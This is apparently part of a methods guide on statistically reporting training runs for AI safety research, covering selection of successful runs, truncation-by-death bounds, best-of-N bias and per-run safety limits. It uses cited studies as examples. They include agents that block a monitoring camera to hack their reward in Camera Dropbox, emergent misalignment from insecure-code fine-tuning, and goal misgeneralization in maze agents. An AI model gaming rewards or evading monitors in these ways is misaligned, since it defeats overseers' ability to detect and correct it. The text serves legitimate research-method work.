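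| Runs that stopped early | 0 | 0 |
| Successful runs (final score of at least 50) | 7 | 10 |
| Run success rate (95% Wilson interval) | 70% (40% to 89%) | 100% (72% to 100%) |
| Mean of all runs (95% bootstrap interval) | 68 (41 to 95) | 90 (88.5 to 91.5) |
| Mean of successful runs | 95 | 90 |
| Mean of failed runs | 5 | No failed runs |
| Lowest, median and highest score | 5, 95, 95 | 86, 90, 94 |
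| All scores | 5, 5, 5, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 86, 87, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 |
| Difference in run success rate, B − A | | 30 points (95% Bayesian interval −4 to 55; Fisher p = 0.21) |

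## Report properties measured only in successful runs

Researchers often study a property only in the runs that succeeded. This is reasonable when they want to know how successful agents work, because an agent that never learned Sokoban reveals little about skilled planning. Successful runs are also enough to show that the property can occur.

Readers can interpret such a result only if they also know:

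- how many runs the researcher started
- how many the researcher kept
- the rule for keeping a run
- how often the failed runs have the same property.

A complete report of the invented experiment with 20 networks would read: "We trained 20 networks, and 12 met our success criterion. Nine of the 12 plan, and so does one of the eight failures." The count for the failures helps readers judge whether planning is connected with success. If six of the eight failures had planned, 75% of each group would plan, and planning could not explain why some networks succeeded.

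The definition of a successful run must not include the property being measured. If a run counts as successful only when the agent completes its task without breaking a safety rule, every successful agent is safe by definition.

### How a comparison of successful runs can mislead

Suppose a researcher trains 100 agents with each of two methods and tests the successful ones for unsafe behaviour:

| | Method A | Method B |
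|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 90 | 50 |
| Successful but unsafe | 18 | 5 |
| Unsafe share of successful runs | 20% | 10% |

B looks twice as safe, but the gap could be due to chance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.13. Even with thousands of runs, the comparison could be misleading because the method affects which runs succeed, so the two groups of successful runs may differ in other ways. Some runs that have bad luck early in training might succeed under A but fail under B. If such runs are more likely to end in an unsafe shortcut, they raise A's unsafe share. A could still be as safe as B, or safer, on the runs that would succeed under either method.

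Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a better treatment may save weaker patients who would otherwise have died. The patients who survive on it are then weaker on average, so a comparison among survivors favours the worse treatment. In one of the textbook's examples, doctors ventilated patients with severe lung injury using either smaller or traditional volumes of air. With smaller volumes, 322 of 431 patients survived, compared with 277 of 429 with traditional volumes. But among the survivors, 16.8% could breathe unaided by day 28 with smaller volumes, compared with 21.3% with traditional volumes. Smaller volumes may have slowed recovery, or they may have kept alive patients who were too ill to recover quickly.

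#### Comparing only the runs that both methods can handle

The usual remedy is principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Applied to training, it sorts runs into four groups: those that would succeed under both methods, only under A, only under B, or under neither. Only the first group allows a comparison of working agents from the same runs. In 1986, the statistician James Robins proposed studying the patients who would survive either treatment, and others later named the approach, according to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016).

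A researcher who trains a run with A does not see what would have happened with B. The data can still limit the possible answers if the researcher assumes that every run that succeeds under B would also succeed under A, which statisticians call monotonicity. B's 50 successes then represent the runs that would succeed under both, and 10% of B's successes are unsafe. A's 90 successes consist of 50 runs that would also succeed under B and 40 that succeed only under A.

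A's 18 unsafe agents could all come from the 40 runs where only A succeeds, making its unsafe rate on the 50 shared runs 0%. They could also all come from the shared runs, making that rate 18/50, or 36%. B's rate is 10%, so A could be anywhere from 10 percentage points safer to 26 points less safe. More runs with the same percentages would not narrow this range.

In general, let a and b be the success rates of the two methods, with a at least as large as b, and let u be the unsafe share of A's successes. A's unsafe rate on the shared runs lies between

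max(0, (a × u − (a − b)) / b) and min(1, a × u / b).

The range is narrow when the success rates are close. If B had succeeded in 85 runs instead of 50, A's unsafe rate on the shared runs would be between 13/85 = 15% and 18/85 = 21%. If B's unsafe rate were 10%, B would then be safer than A on the shared runs, apart from sampling error.

In the textbook's analysis of the ventilation trial, smaller volumes lowered the share of patients breathing unaided by between 1.9 and 17.6 points among those who would have survived either way. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between a 26.7-point decrease and a 3.9-point increase, which includes no effect.

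#### Lee bounds for scores and costs

The same reasoning works for properties measured on a scale. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) explains the method through its original application, economist David Lee's study of JobCorps, a US job-training programme. Wages exist only for people who have jobs, and the programme can affect who gets a job. Lee's method removes the highest or lowest wages from the group with the higher employment rate until the two groups' rates are equal.

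Suppose eight of ten runs succeed with method A, with safety costs of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Six of ten succeed with method B, with an average cost of 8. Under monotonicity, six of A's eight successes are shared runs, but the researcher does not know which six. The six lowest costs average 7 and the six highest average 11, so A's average cost on the shared runs could be anywhere from 1 below B's to 3 above it.

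Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Semenova found that it fails even for JobCorps, because the programme raised some people's chances of having a job and lowered others'. Semenova instead lets the direction of the effect depend on characteristics recorded beforehand. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) offers an alternative when only a small share of people violate the assumption.

Training methods can violate monotonicity too. A larger step size might help some runs that would otherwise get stuck but destabilise others. Without monotonicity, between 40 and 50 of every 100 runs in the example could succeed under both methods. On those runs, A's unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, and B's from 0% to 12.5%. In *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, Yang and Ding (2018) acknowledge that many such bounds are too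 wide to be useful. They narrow the bounds using detailed records of when patients died.

### Can two methods share a run?

A patient exists before treatment begins, so we can ask how the same patient would have fared with another drug. It is less clear what "the same run under another method" means. Matching runs by seed, the obvious choice, does not work when the two methods draw random numbers in a different order, because the random events in the two runs are then unrelated.

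Even one program can lose its place in the random number sequence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this with a trained agent that used software tools. Two fresh runs with the same seed matched exactly. The researchers then restored exact copies of 24 saved states in newly seeded processes. Depending on how often the tools failed, 9 or 20 of the copies behaved differently from the original run. When the researchers also restored the position in the random number sequence, none of the copies did.

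A researcher can make the seed fix more of a run's circumstances. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes that, for a given seed, every method start from the same checkpoint and use the same data split. But the bounds also require each run to have only one possible outcome under each method. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) states this as the assumption that there is "only one version of treatment". If rounding differences can turn a successful run into a failure with the same seed and method, there is no fixed group of runs that would succeed under both methods.

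Researchers can check whether seeds matter by training each seed twice with the same method and recording whether each run succeeds. They can also train each seed with both methods and observe both outcomes. The textbook discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's objection that claims about a patient's outcomes under two treatments are metaphysical, because nobody can ever observe both. This objection does not apply when training is fully repeatable.

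If seeds do not affect success, an average of 45 in 100 seeds would succeed under both methods (0.9 × 0.5). B's result with a seed would then not help predict A's, so A's unsafe rate on those 45 seeds would be about 20%, the same as among all of A's successes. Bjorck and colleagues found near-zero correlation between runs with the same start, which suggests that some real experiments are close to this case. Comparing 20% with 10% then fairly describes the agents that each method produces when it succeeds. But it does not prove that B's training rule discourages unsafe behaviour, since B might succeed only when early luck makes the task easy.

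#### Questions that include the failures

A question that has an answer for every run is often better. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes the causal target of a comparison among survivors as undefined until the researcher refines the question, for example by making death part of the outcome. In training, the outcome could be whether a run produces a safe, working agent, which happens in 72% of A's runs and 45% of B's. Another possible outcome is an unsafe, working agent, which A produces in 18% of runs and B in 5%.

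The two outcomes favour different methods. Someone who can do only one run and has a good safety test might choose A, while someone without such a test might choose B. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that such combined outcomes mix the effect on survival with the effect on the property of interest, so the report should also give the run success rates.

*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes outcomes that nobody recorded from outcomes that do not exist. A failed run differs from a dead patient because the agent still has weights and behaviour, so a researcher can usually test it for planning or safety violations. But the question of how the agent would treat an opportunity it never reaches may have no answer.

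### Failed agents can look safe

Including failed runs can create the opposite error, because an agent with few abilities can do little harm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) provides an example. MONA is a training method intended to prevent reward hacking, which is when an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. The agent learns to pursue only short-term reward, which an overseer with more foresight gives for actions it approves of.

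In Camera Dropbox, an agent has to complete a simple task on a 4 × 4 grid while a camera monitors it. If it blocks the camera, it can score twice, which counts as reward hacking. Heath compared the published results for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with new versions in which a trained classifier replaced the perfectly informed overseer. The percentages describe attempts at the task, not training runs:

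| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfectly informed overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best run with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

Heath does not report a failure rate for the learned overseer, but the other two rates imply about 88%. Neither version of MONA showed any reward hacking, though the agent with the learned overseer rarely did anything useful, and Heath warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". The learned-overseer agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have taught it either to do the task or to hack the reward.

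The result is also the best from a set of trials with different settings, most with one seed each. It shows that the software runs and that this agent did not hack in the test, but it is very weak evidence that learned overseers prevent hacking.

#### Separating safe choices from inability

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured the same problem in agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could cause harm, such as a page that asks for payment when the user only wanted to download a song. They classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or not useful. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the payment page avoids the purchase without making a safe choice.

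| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Not useful | Unsafe share of useful or harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

AutoGLM 9B avoided harm 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it made a safe choice in only 19.0% of cases. When it did take a relevant action, it was more than twice as likely as Gemini to choose the unsafe one. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots, expresses this relationship as a formula:

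violation rate = share of attempts that engage with the task × violation rate among those attempts.

For AutoGLM 9B, this is 28.5% × 33.3% = 9.5%. A model can therefore have a low violation rate because it makes good choices or because it rarely engages.

The last column of the table is also an imperfect measure of safety, because it covers 72% of the moments for Gemini and 28% for AutoGLM, and AutoGLM may have managed to act mainly on the simplest screens. The comparison of methods A and B has the same selection problem.

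A more direct check tests whether the agent could have completed the task. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, pairs risky tasks with "capability twins", which supply the permission or resource the risky version lacks so that the agent can complete the task legitimately. If an agent completes the twin but stops at the risky task, inability is less likely to be the reason it stopped.

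#### Failure is not always harmless

It would be equally wrong to assume that failed agents are safe. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, tested robot-control models on simulated tasks with hazards such as hot surfaces and fragile objects. The table shows the strongest and weakest of the four models with full results:

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
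|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT failed more often than OpenVLA-oft and violated a safety rule in a larger share of its failed attempts (54% compared with 29%). But *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that a model's rank by success only weakly predicted its rank by safety among similar tasks.

### The success-by-violation table

Failure can hide violations or cause them, so a report should count success and violations together. Lyu and colleagues did this for attempts by trained models, and researchers can do the same for training runs. Besides a success criterion, they need a violation criterion, such as the limit of 25 on the average cost per episode in CRAX.

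Suppose the researcher in the earlier example now tests the failed agents as well:

| | Successful, no violation | Successful, violation | Failed, no violation | Failed, violation | Runs started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 72 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Method B | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

B still has fewer violations among its successful runs, 10% compared with 20%, but it has more among all runs, 25% compared with 19%, because many of its failed agents are dangerous. The rate among successful runs is more relevant to someone who will discard failed agents. The rate among all runs is more relevant to someone who trains physical robots, because a failed agent can cause damage before anyone discards it. Readers can calculate both rates from the table, but they can't calculate one rate from the other alone.

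The cell for failed runs without violations should also include how many of those agents ever had an opportunity to violate the rule. If 28 of B's 30 agents never reached the hazard, those 28 are evidence of incompetence rather than safety. *SafeStage* (2026), another robot benchmark, gives the same reason for reading the violation rate together with the success rate.

### The best run looks better than it is

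Publishing only the best run is an extreme way to select for success. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) showed early on why this is risky even when the scores are accurate. They trained ten models with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, then had every model play 100 games. A single model's scores often varied widely. On Breakout, the scores of models trained with PPO covered almost the whole range possible on the first level. On Q\*bert, the scores of models trained with the A2C algorithm formed two clusters, and the overall mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores.

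These differences were between games played by one model, so they are evaluation noise, not variation between runs. But they affect the choice between runs, because luck usually accounts for part of the highest-scoring model's score, as it does for the best of many settings. Henderson and colleagues had already called maximum scores inadequate for comparing algorithms fairly.

#### Simulating the best of ten

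Suppose the true scores of trained models average 70, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs, and each evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simulation can draw ten models, evaluate each once, pick the highest score and then evaluate the winner again. With normally distributed scores and many repetitions, the averages approach these values:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All ten models | 70.0 |
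| Best model, in the evaluation that selected it | 80.9 |
| Same model, in a fresh evaluation | 75.4 |
| A new run of the same procedure | 70.0 |

The highest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07, so the highest score is about 10.9 points above 70. Half of the variance comes from real differences between the models, so about half of that lead remains in a new evaluation.

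The fresh evaluation corrects the selected model's score, but it doesn't show what the training method usually achieves. That requires the scores of all ten runs or of a new set of runs.

Selecting the maximum also favours methods with variable results. If one method averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 and another averages 75 with a standard deviation of 3, the expected best of ten runs is 85.4 for the first and 79.6 for the second, so the worse method ranks higher. The selection can also affect safety. In Camera Dropbox, an agent can score twice by blocking the camera, so choosing the run with the highest reward would favour agents that hack.

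Choosing among checkpoints causes the same bias. Suppose an agent solves 50% of levels at each of its last 20 checkpoints, and the researcher tests each checkpoint on a new sample of 100 levels. The best of the 20 results will average about 59%, although the agent has not improved.

#### How the bias grows, and how to remove it

The bias grows with the number of candidates, but at a slowing rate. In simulations for *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same data inflated the result by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that privately tests 20 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and publishes only the best. This raised the expected top score by about 50 points.

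As with tuning, researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on one set of data and reporting its score on another. Clary and colleagues suggest collecting new scores from the winner, which takes far less compute than training more models. If new test cases are scarce, a researcher can choose the winner on half of the available cases and score it on the other half. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeated such a split 200 times per benchmark to check a correction for this bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* found almost no bias when it averaged the results of repeated splits.

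For a claim about a training method, the fresh data must include new training runs. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms. In the final stage, the researchers trained the five best candidates with three seeds each and selected the one with the highest average. Their main results come from the same stage. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the selected algorithm raised the average return from 6.8 to 964.7, but its three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

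One run learned the task and two did not. This is good evidence that the new algorithm can succeed, but the 95% Wilson interval for its run success rate is 6% to 79%, even before accounting for the fact that it was selected from five candidates. Rerunning only the selected algorithm with new seeds would give an estimate free of that selection effect.

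## Test whether a safety property holds in every run

A safety limit should hold for whichever agent people end up using, but an average over runs can meet the limit while some of the agents break it. Suppose an agent counts as safe if its average cost stays below 25 per episode, the limit in CRAX, and ten runs of one procedure end with these costs:

15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 55, 55

The mean cost is (8 × 15 + 2 × 55)/10 = 23, so the procedure meets the limit on average. But two of the ten agents have more than twice the permitted cost, and the low costs of the other eight don't protect someone who uses one of these two.

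It is better to apply the limit to each final model separately and then summarise the results:

| Summary | Ten-run example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs within the limit (95% Wilson interval) | 80% (49% to 94%) | How far the other runs exceed the limit |
| Worst run | 55 | How common such runs are |
| 90th percentile of cost | 55, with no reliable upper limit from ten runs | What happens in the worst tenth of runs |

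A paper that reports its worst run should also report the number of runs, because the worst result tends to get worse as researchers train more of them. If 10% of runs break the limit, the worst of five runs will probably be within it, but the worst of 50 almost certainly will not. A method can therefore look safer just because its developers trained fewer runs.

An upper percentile is more stable, but estimating it takes many runs. The highest observed cost reaches the true 90th percentile only if at least one run falls in the worst tenth. As with detecting a 10% failure rate, 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of this, and ten runs give only a 65% chance. The bounds for runs that all succeed also apply to any cost that no run exceeded, so ten runs that each cost at most 55 show with 95% confidence that at least 74% of future runs will cost no more than 55.

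The cost of a single run is also an average, taken over episodes. An average of 15 could mean a cost of 15 in every episode, or 0 in 97 episodes out of 100 and 500 in the other three. If rare accidents matter, the criterion should also limit the share of episodes above a certain cost. Because unwanted behaviour can begin partway through training, the criterion should specify which checkpoint to test.

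### Separate real differences from measurement noise

An agent with a measured cost of 26 may have a true cost of 24. To judge whether runs really differ, a researcher can use a two-level model:

measured cost = average over all runs + deviation of this run + noise in this evaluation.

As before, let B be the standard deviation between runs and W the standard deviation of repeated evaluations of one model. Both can be estimated in four steps:

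1. Evaluate each of the n final models k times, with new episodes each time.
2. Calculate the variance of each model's k results. The average of these variances estimates W².
3. Average each model's k results, and calculate the variance of the n averages. This estimates B² + W²/k, because some noise remains in each average.
4. Subtract W²/k to get B². If the result is negative, use zero.

Suppose five models have average costs of 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 over four evaluations each, and W is 6. The variance of the averages is (36 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 36)/4 = 20. Evaluation noise contributes 36/4 = 9 of that, nearly half, so B² is 11 and B is about 3.3.

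The last model's cost of 26 has a standard error of 3, so it's unclear whether the model breaks the limit. Statisticians often pull such a value towards the mean in proportion to the noise. Here, 11/20 of the variance is real, which gives a best guess of 20 + 0.55 × 6 = 23.3. This correction assumes that the runs are roughly normally distributed. If they form two clusters, it could move a dangerous model's estimate below the limit. Evaluating the doubtful model again is safer, and 36 evaluations would reduce the standard error to 1.

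The estimate of B itself is rough with so few runs. Its 95% confidence interval here extends from 0 to about 12.5.

If a difference between runs is mostly noise, it shrinks as the evaluation grows. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the training data at least as well as the other but gave better-aligned answers to unrelated questions. The largest gap in alignment within such a pair kept shrinking as they added evaluation samples, whereas a real difference would have levelled off above zero.

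### An effect that changed sign between runs

Measurement noise can also be the smaller problem. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides, and people can use that text to oversee the model only if the text influences the decision.

To test this, Mendi and Bent compared how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway with how many changed when they inserted neutral filler instead. If the content of the reasoning matters, half of it should preserve more decisions than filler does. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

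They then trained the model three times with each of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether decisions were correct, and the other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions and bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

With the first reward, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in one, yet all three results were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.02 or lower. This can happen because each test assesses whether one trained model's gap would persist on other conversations. The p-values don't show what the next training run would produce. A researcher who had trained only the second model could have reported, with p = 0.0015, that half of the real reasoning preserves fewer decisions than filler.

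The two-level model separates real differences between runs from noise. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.1 points for each gap, or a noise variance of about 4.4. With the first reward, the variance of the three gaps is 83. About 95% of that comes from differences between runs, and B is about 9 points. With the bonus, the variance is only 5.7, and most of it is noise.

Three runs per reward are too few to establish that the bonus makes training more consistent, although it seems to. If both rewards gave equally variable runs, the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller would still be at least this high about 13% of the time. The difference between the two means, 5.6 points, is about the same size as its standard error, 5.4. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards, and they do not rank the two rewards.

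### When seeds matter more than the setting

A much larger experiment shows how far variation between seeds can outweigh a small effect. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model writes lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model scores them. The judge has a hidden preference for one animal, for instance because its instructions say that it loves sloths. The student never sees these instructions, and lists that contain the animal's name get the lowest score in their group. Kim and Choi wanted to know whether the student would still come to prefer the same animal.

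For each seed, they trained two students whose judges preferred different animals, then measured how far each student moved towards its own judge's animal relative to the other. They did this with 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of 46 settings, which differed in the student model, the type of list, the pair of animals and how the judge got its preference. The average shift was statistically significant in 18 settings, always towards the judge's animal. In two of those 18 settings, they also removed the difference between the two judges' scores, and the shift disappeared.

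The average of eight pairs had a reliability of only 0.50 to 0.60. In other words, 50–60% of the variance among the settings' averages reflected real differences between settings, and the rest came from chance differences between pairs. A standard formula converts the reliability R of an average of eight into the reliability of a single result:

reliability of one pair = R / (8 − 7R).

This gives 0.11 to 0.16, so chance accounts for about 84–89% of the variance among single pairs. Most of that chance variance must come from training rather than evaluation noise, because the researchers read the students' exact probabilities on 40 fixed test items instead of sampling answers.

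Even eight pairs could therefore be misleading. In one setting with otters and beavers, the first eight pairs averaged a shift of +0.038 (p = 0.031), but 12 more averaged −0.001. In another, with warblers and slugs, the first eight averaged an unconvincing +0.018 (p = 0.28), but the next eight averaged +0.091, and every pair moved towards the judge's animal. A shift of 0.035 means the odds of one animal's name against the other differ by about 7% between the two students.

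An effect can also be established on average without occurring every time. All pairs moved in the judge's direction in only two of the 18 established settings, and in one setting only 15 of 24 did. But a pair that moves the other way is weak evidence about either student, because two students also drift apart by chance. When Kim and Choi gave both students in a pair the same reward in one setting, eight pairs still averaged −0.034, compared with +0.073 when the judges differed.

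The same caution applies to traits that matter more for safety. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs per setting. In the setting with the strongest final effect, the average shift towards harshness was 0.95 standard deviations. If the shifts were normally distributed, about 83% of pairs would shift towards harshness and 17% away from it. They can claim that this training makes students harsher on average, but not that it does so in every run.

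### The colour-versus-shape experiment

Large effects can also depend on the seed. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 maze agents and showed that agents equally good at their training task can have strong and opposite preferences. Goal misgeneralization means that, outside its training environment, an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

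In training, the agent sees an image of a maze and gets a reward only when it reaches a yellow line. Its designers might want it to seek lines or to seek yellow things, and either behaviour earns full reward. The researchers tested which it had learned by putting it in a maze with a yellow gem and a line of another colour. In an earlier experiment, agents reliably chose the yellow gem over a red line.

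Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the mazes to 5 × 5 squares without dead ends, which cut training from about 40 hours on a GPU to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, long enough for all of them to converge. Only the seed differed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded two things:

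- Competence, measured by the average number of steps to reach an object. A trained agent takes about 4 and a random one about 96.
- Preference, measured by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most remained competent. A researcher who had tested only the red line would have concluded that nearly all the agents follow colour.

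#### What the agents had learned

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line but not a red one, and the reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red grid.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The apparent choice between colour and shape was thus largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

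Another experiment showed that this explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful. They expected these agents to agree, but the agents again split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this result.

#### One agent in 512

They next trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in a single channel.

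Measurement noise can't explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes, because the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. Noise may well explain the circular preferences of Agent-6406, which slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. These preferences were so close to 50% that Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the circularity almost certainly a statistical artefact.

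If a behaviour appears in one run out of 512, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/512) ≈ 1,533.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a one-in-512 behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 512 | 63% |
| 1,533 | 95% |

At 40 minutes per run, 1,533 runs would take about 43 days on one GPU. In the original mazes, at 40 hours per run, they would take about seven years.

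The true rate of Agent-439's behaviour is very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. The researchers also found this agent by searching through 512 × 22 measurements after training, without deciding in advance what to look for. The more comparisons they make, the more likely some agent is to be unique in one of them. The search is good evidence that rare behaviour exists, but estimating its frequency would require new runs and a definition fixed in advance.

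Unusual behaviour of some kind is more common than any one kind. The paper lists ten unusual agents among the 512, including Agent-6406. Excluding Agent-6406, 9 of the 512 (about 1.8%) are unusual, so about 170 runs would give a 95% chance of including at least one unusual agent. But an unusual agent is hard to recognise without many others to compare it with.

### Underspecification

These agents differ because their training is underspecified, meaning that several solutions do equally well on the training task. Which one a run finds depends on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek took the concept of underspecification from D'Amour and colleagues, who showed in 2022, in several areas of machine learning, that retraining a model with a new seed can leave its ordinary test score unchanged but alter its performance on unfamiliar data.

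As before, S means that a run succeeds and T means that its model has the property. If every solution that earns high reward has property T, P(T given S) is 1 regardless of the seed. If only some of them do, P(T given S) depends on how often training ends at each solution. Training reward doesn't indicate this, and neither a higher reward nor a longer test on familiar mazes will help.

Researchers can respond by testing every run in situations where the possible solutions lead to different actions, as in the green-line test. They can also change the training to rule out the unwanted solutions. For example, if some training mazes contained yellow gems that earned nothing, an agent that ignored shape would lose reward. Researchers who change the training still need to test every run, because in the red-line experiment, removing the one ambiguity that the researchers knew about did not make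 the agents behave alike.

### Two seeds are not enough for "every run"

Tests of safety properties in large language models usually have to rely on far fewer runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and planned two seeds for each.

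This was supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how often reinforcement learning runs would diverge. But the inference is the same, since the researchers observed a safety property in a few runs and wanted to know whether the procedure produces it reliably.

For each of two seeds, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and one on secure code. Each copy completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive gap means insecure code made the model less aligned. They counted a model as consistently misaligned if the gap was positive and statistically significant with both seeds.

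Two models met this criterion. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 points. Three more had a significant gap with only one seed. The number of unaffected models is six in the paper's text but seven in its summary table. The detailed results show that the difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed and so should count as incomplete rather than unaffected. The other six showed no significant misalignment with either seed.

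#### Do the seeds really differ?

For the three models with one significant result, the right test of whether the seed affected the outcome compares the gaps in the two runs directly. Two runs that hardly differ can produce one significant and one non-significant result, so that split alone does not show that the seed determined the outcome.

For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gaps were 1.34 (p = 0.205) and 2.29 (p = 0.010). A p-value of 0.205 corresponds to 1.27 standard errors, so the first gap has a standard error of 1.34/1.27 = 1.06. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the second. The gaps differ by 0.95, with a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²) = 1.38, which gives p = 0.49. Where the paper reports only p < 0.001, the values in the table assume that both seeds have the same standard error.

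| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | p-value for the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | about 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.005 |

None of the three models labelled inconsistent shows a significant difference between seeds. The strongest evidence of a difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper counts as unaffected. With the second seed, insecure code made this model slightly but significantly more aligned. Even this evidence is borderline, because correcting for tests of all 11 models with two seeds would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

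The classification also depends on how precisely the researchers measured each model. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's gap of 1.34 did not count as misalignment, while Qwen3-235B's smaller gap of 1.02 did, because Qwen3-235B's standard error was less than a third as large. A per-run safety criterion should therefore set a limit on the size of the effect, such as one point, and researchers should report each run's gap with a confidence interval. Some runs will then be undecided until the researchers collect more answers.

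#### What two runs can establish

At 95% confidence, the true share of misaligned runs could be as low as 22% if two out of two runs are misaligned, and as high as 78% if neither is. "Consistent" and "unaffected" accurately describe the runs that Schreiber and Goldstein observed, but neither description supports a claim about every run.

The counts alone could arise even if all the models were equally susceptible. Among the 11 models with two seeds, 7 of 22 results were misaligned, or 32%. If every model had a 32% chance of misalignment with each seed, about one model would be misaligned with both seeds, five with one and five with neither. The actual numbers were two, three and six. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence that the models differ, since DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps were large with both seeds and larger models tended to have larger gaps.

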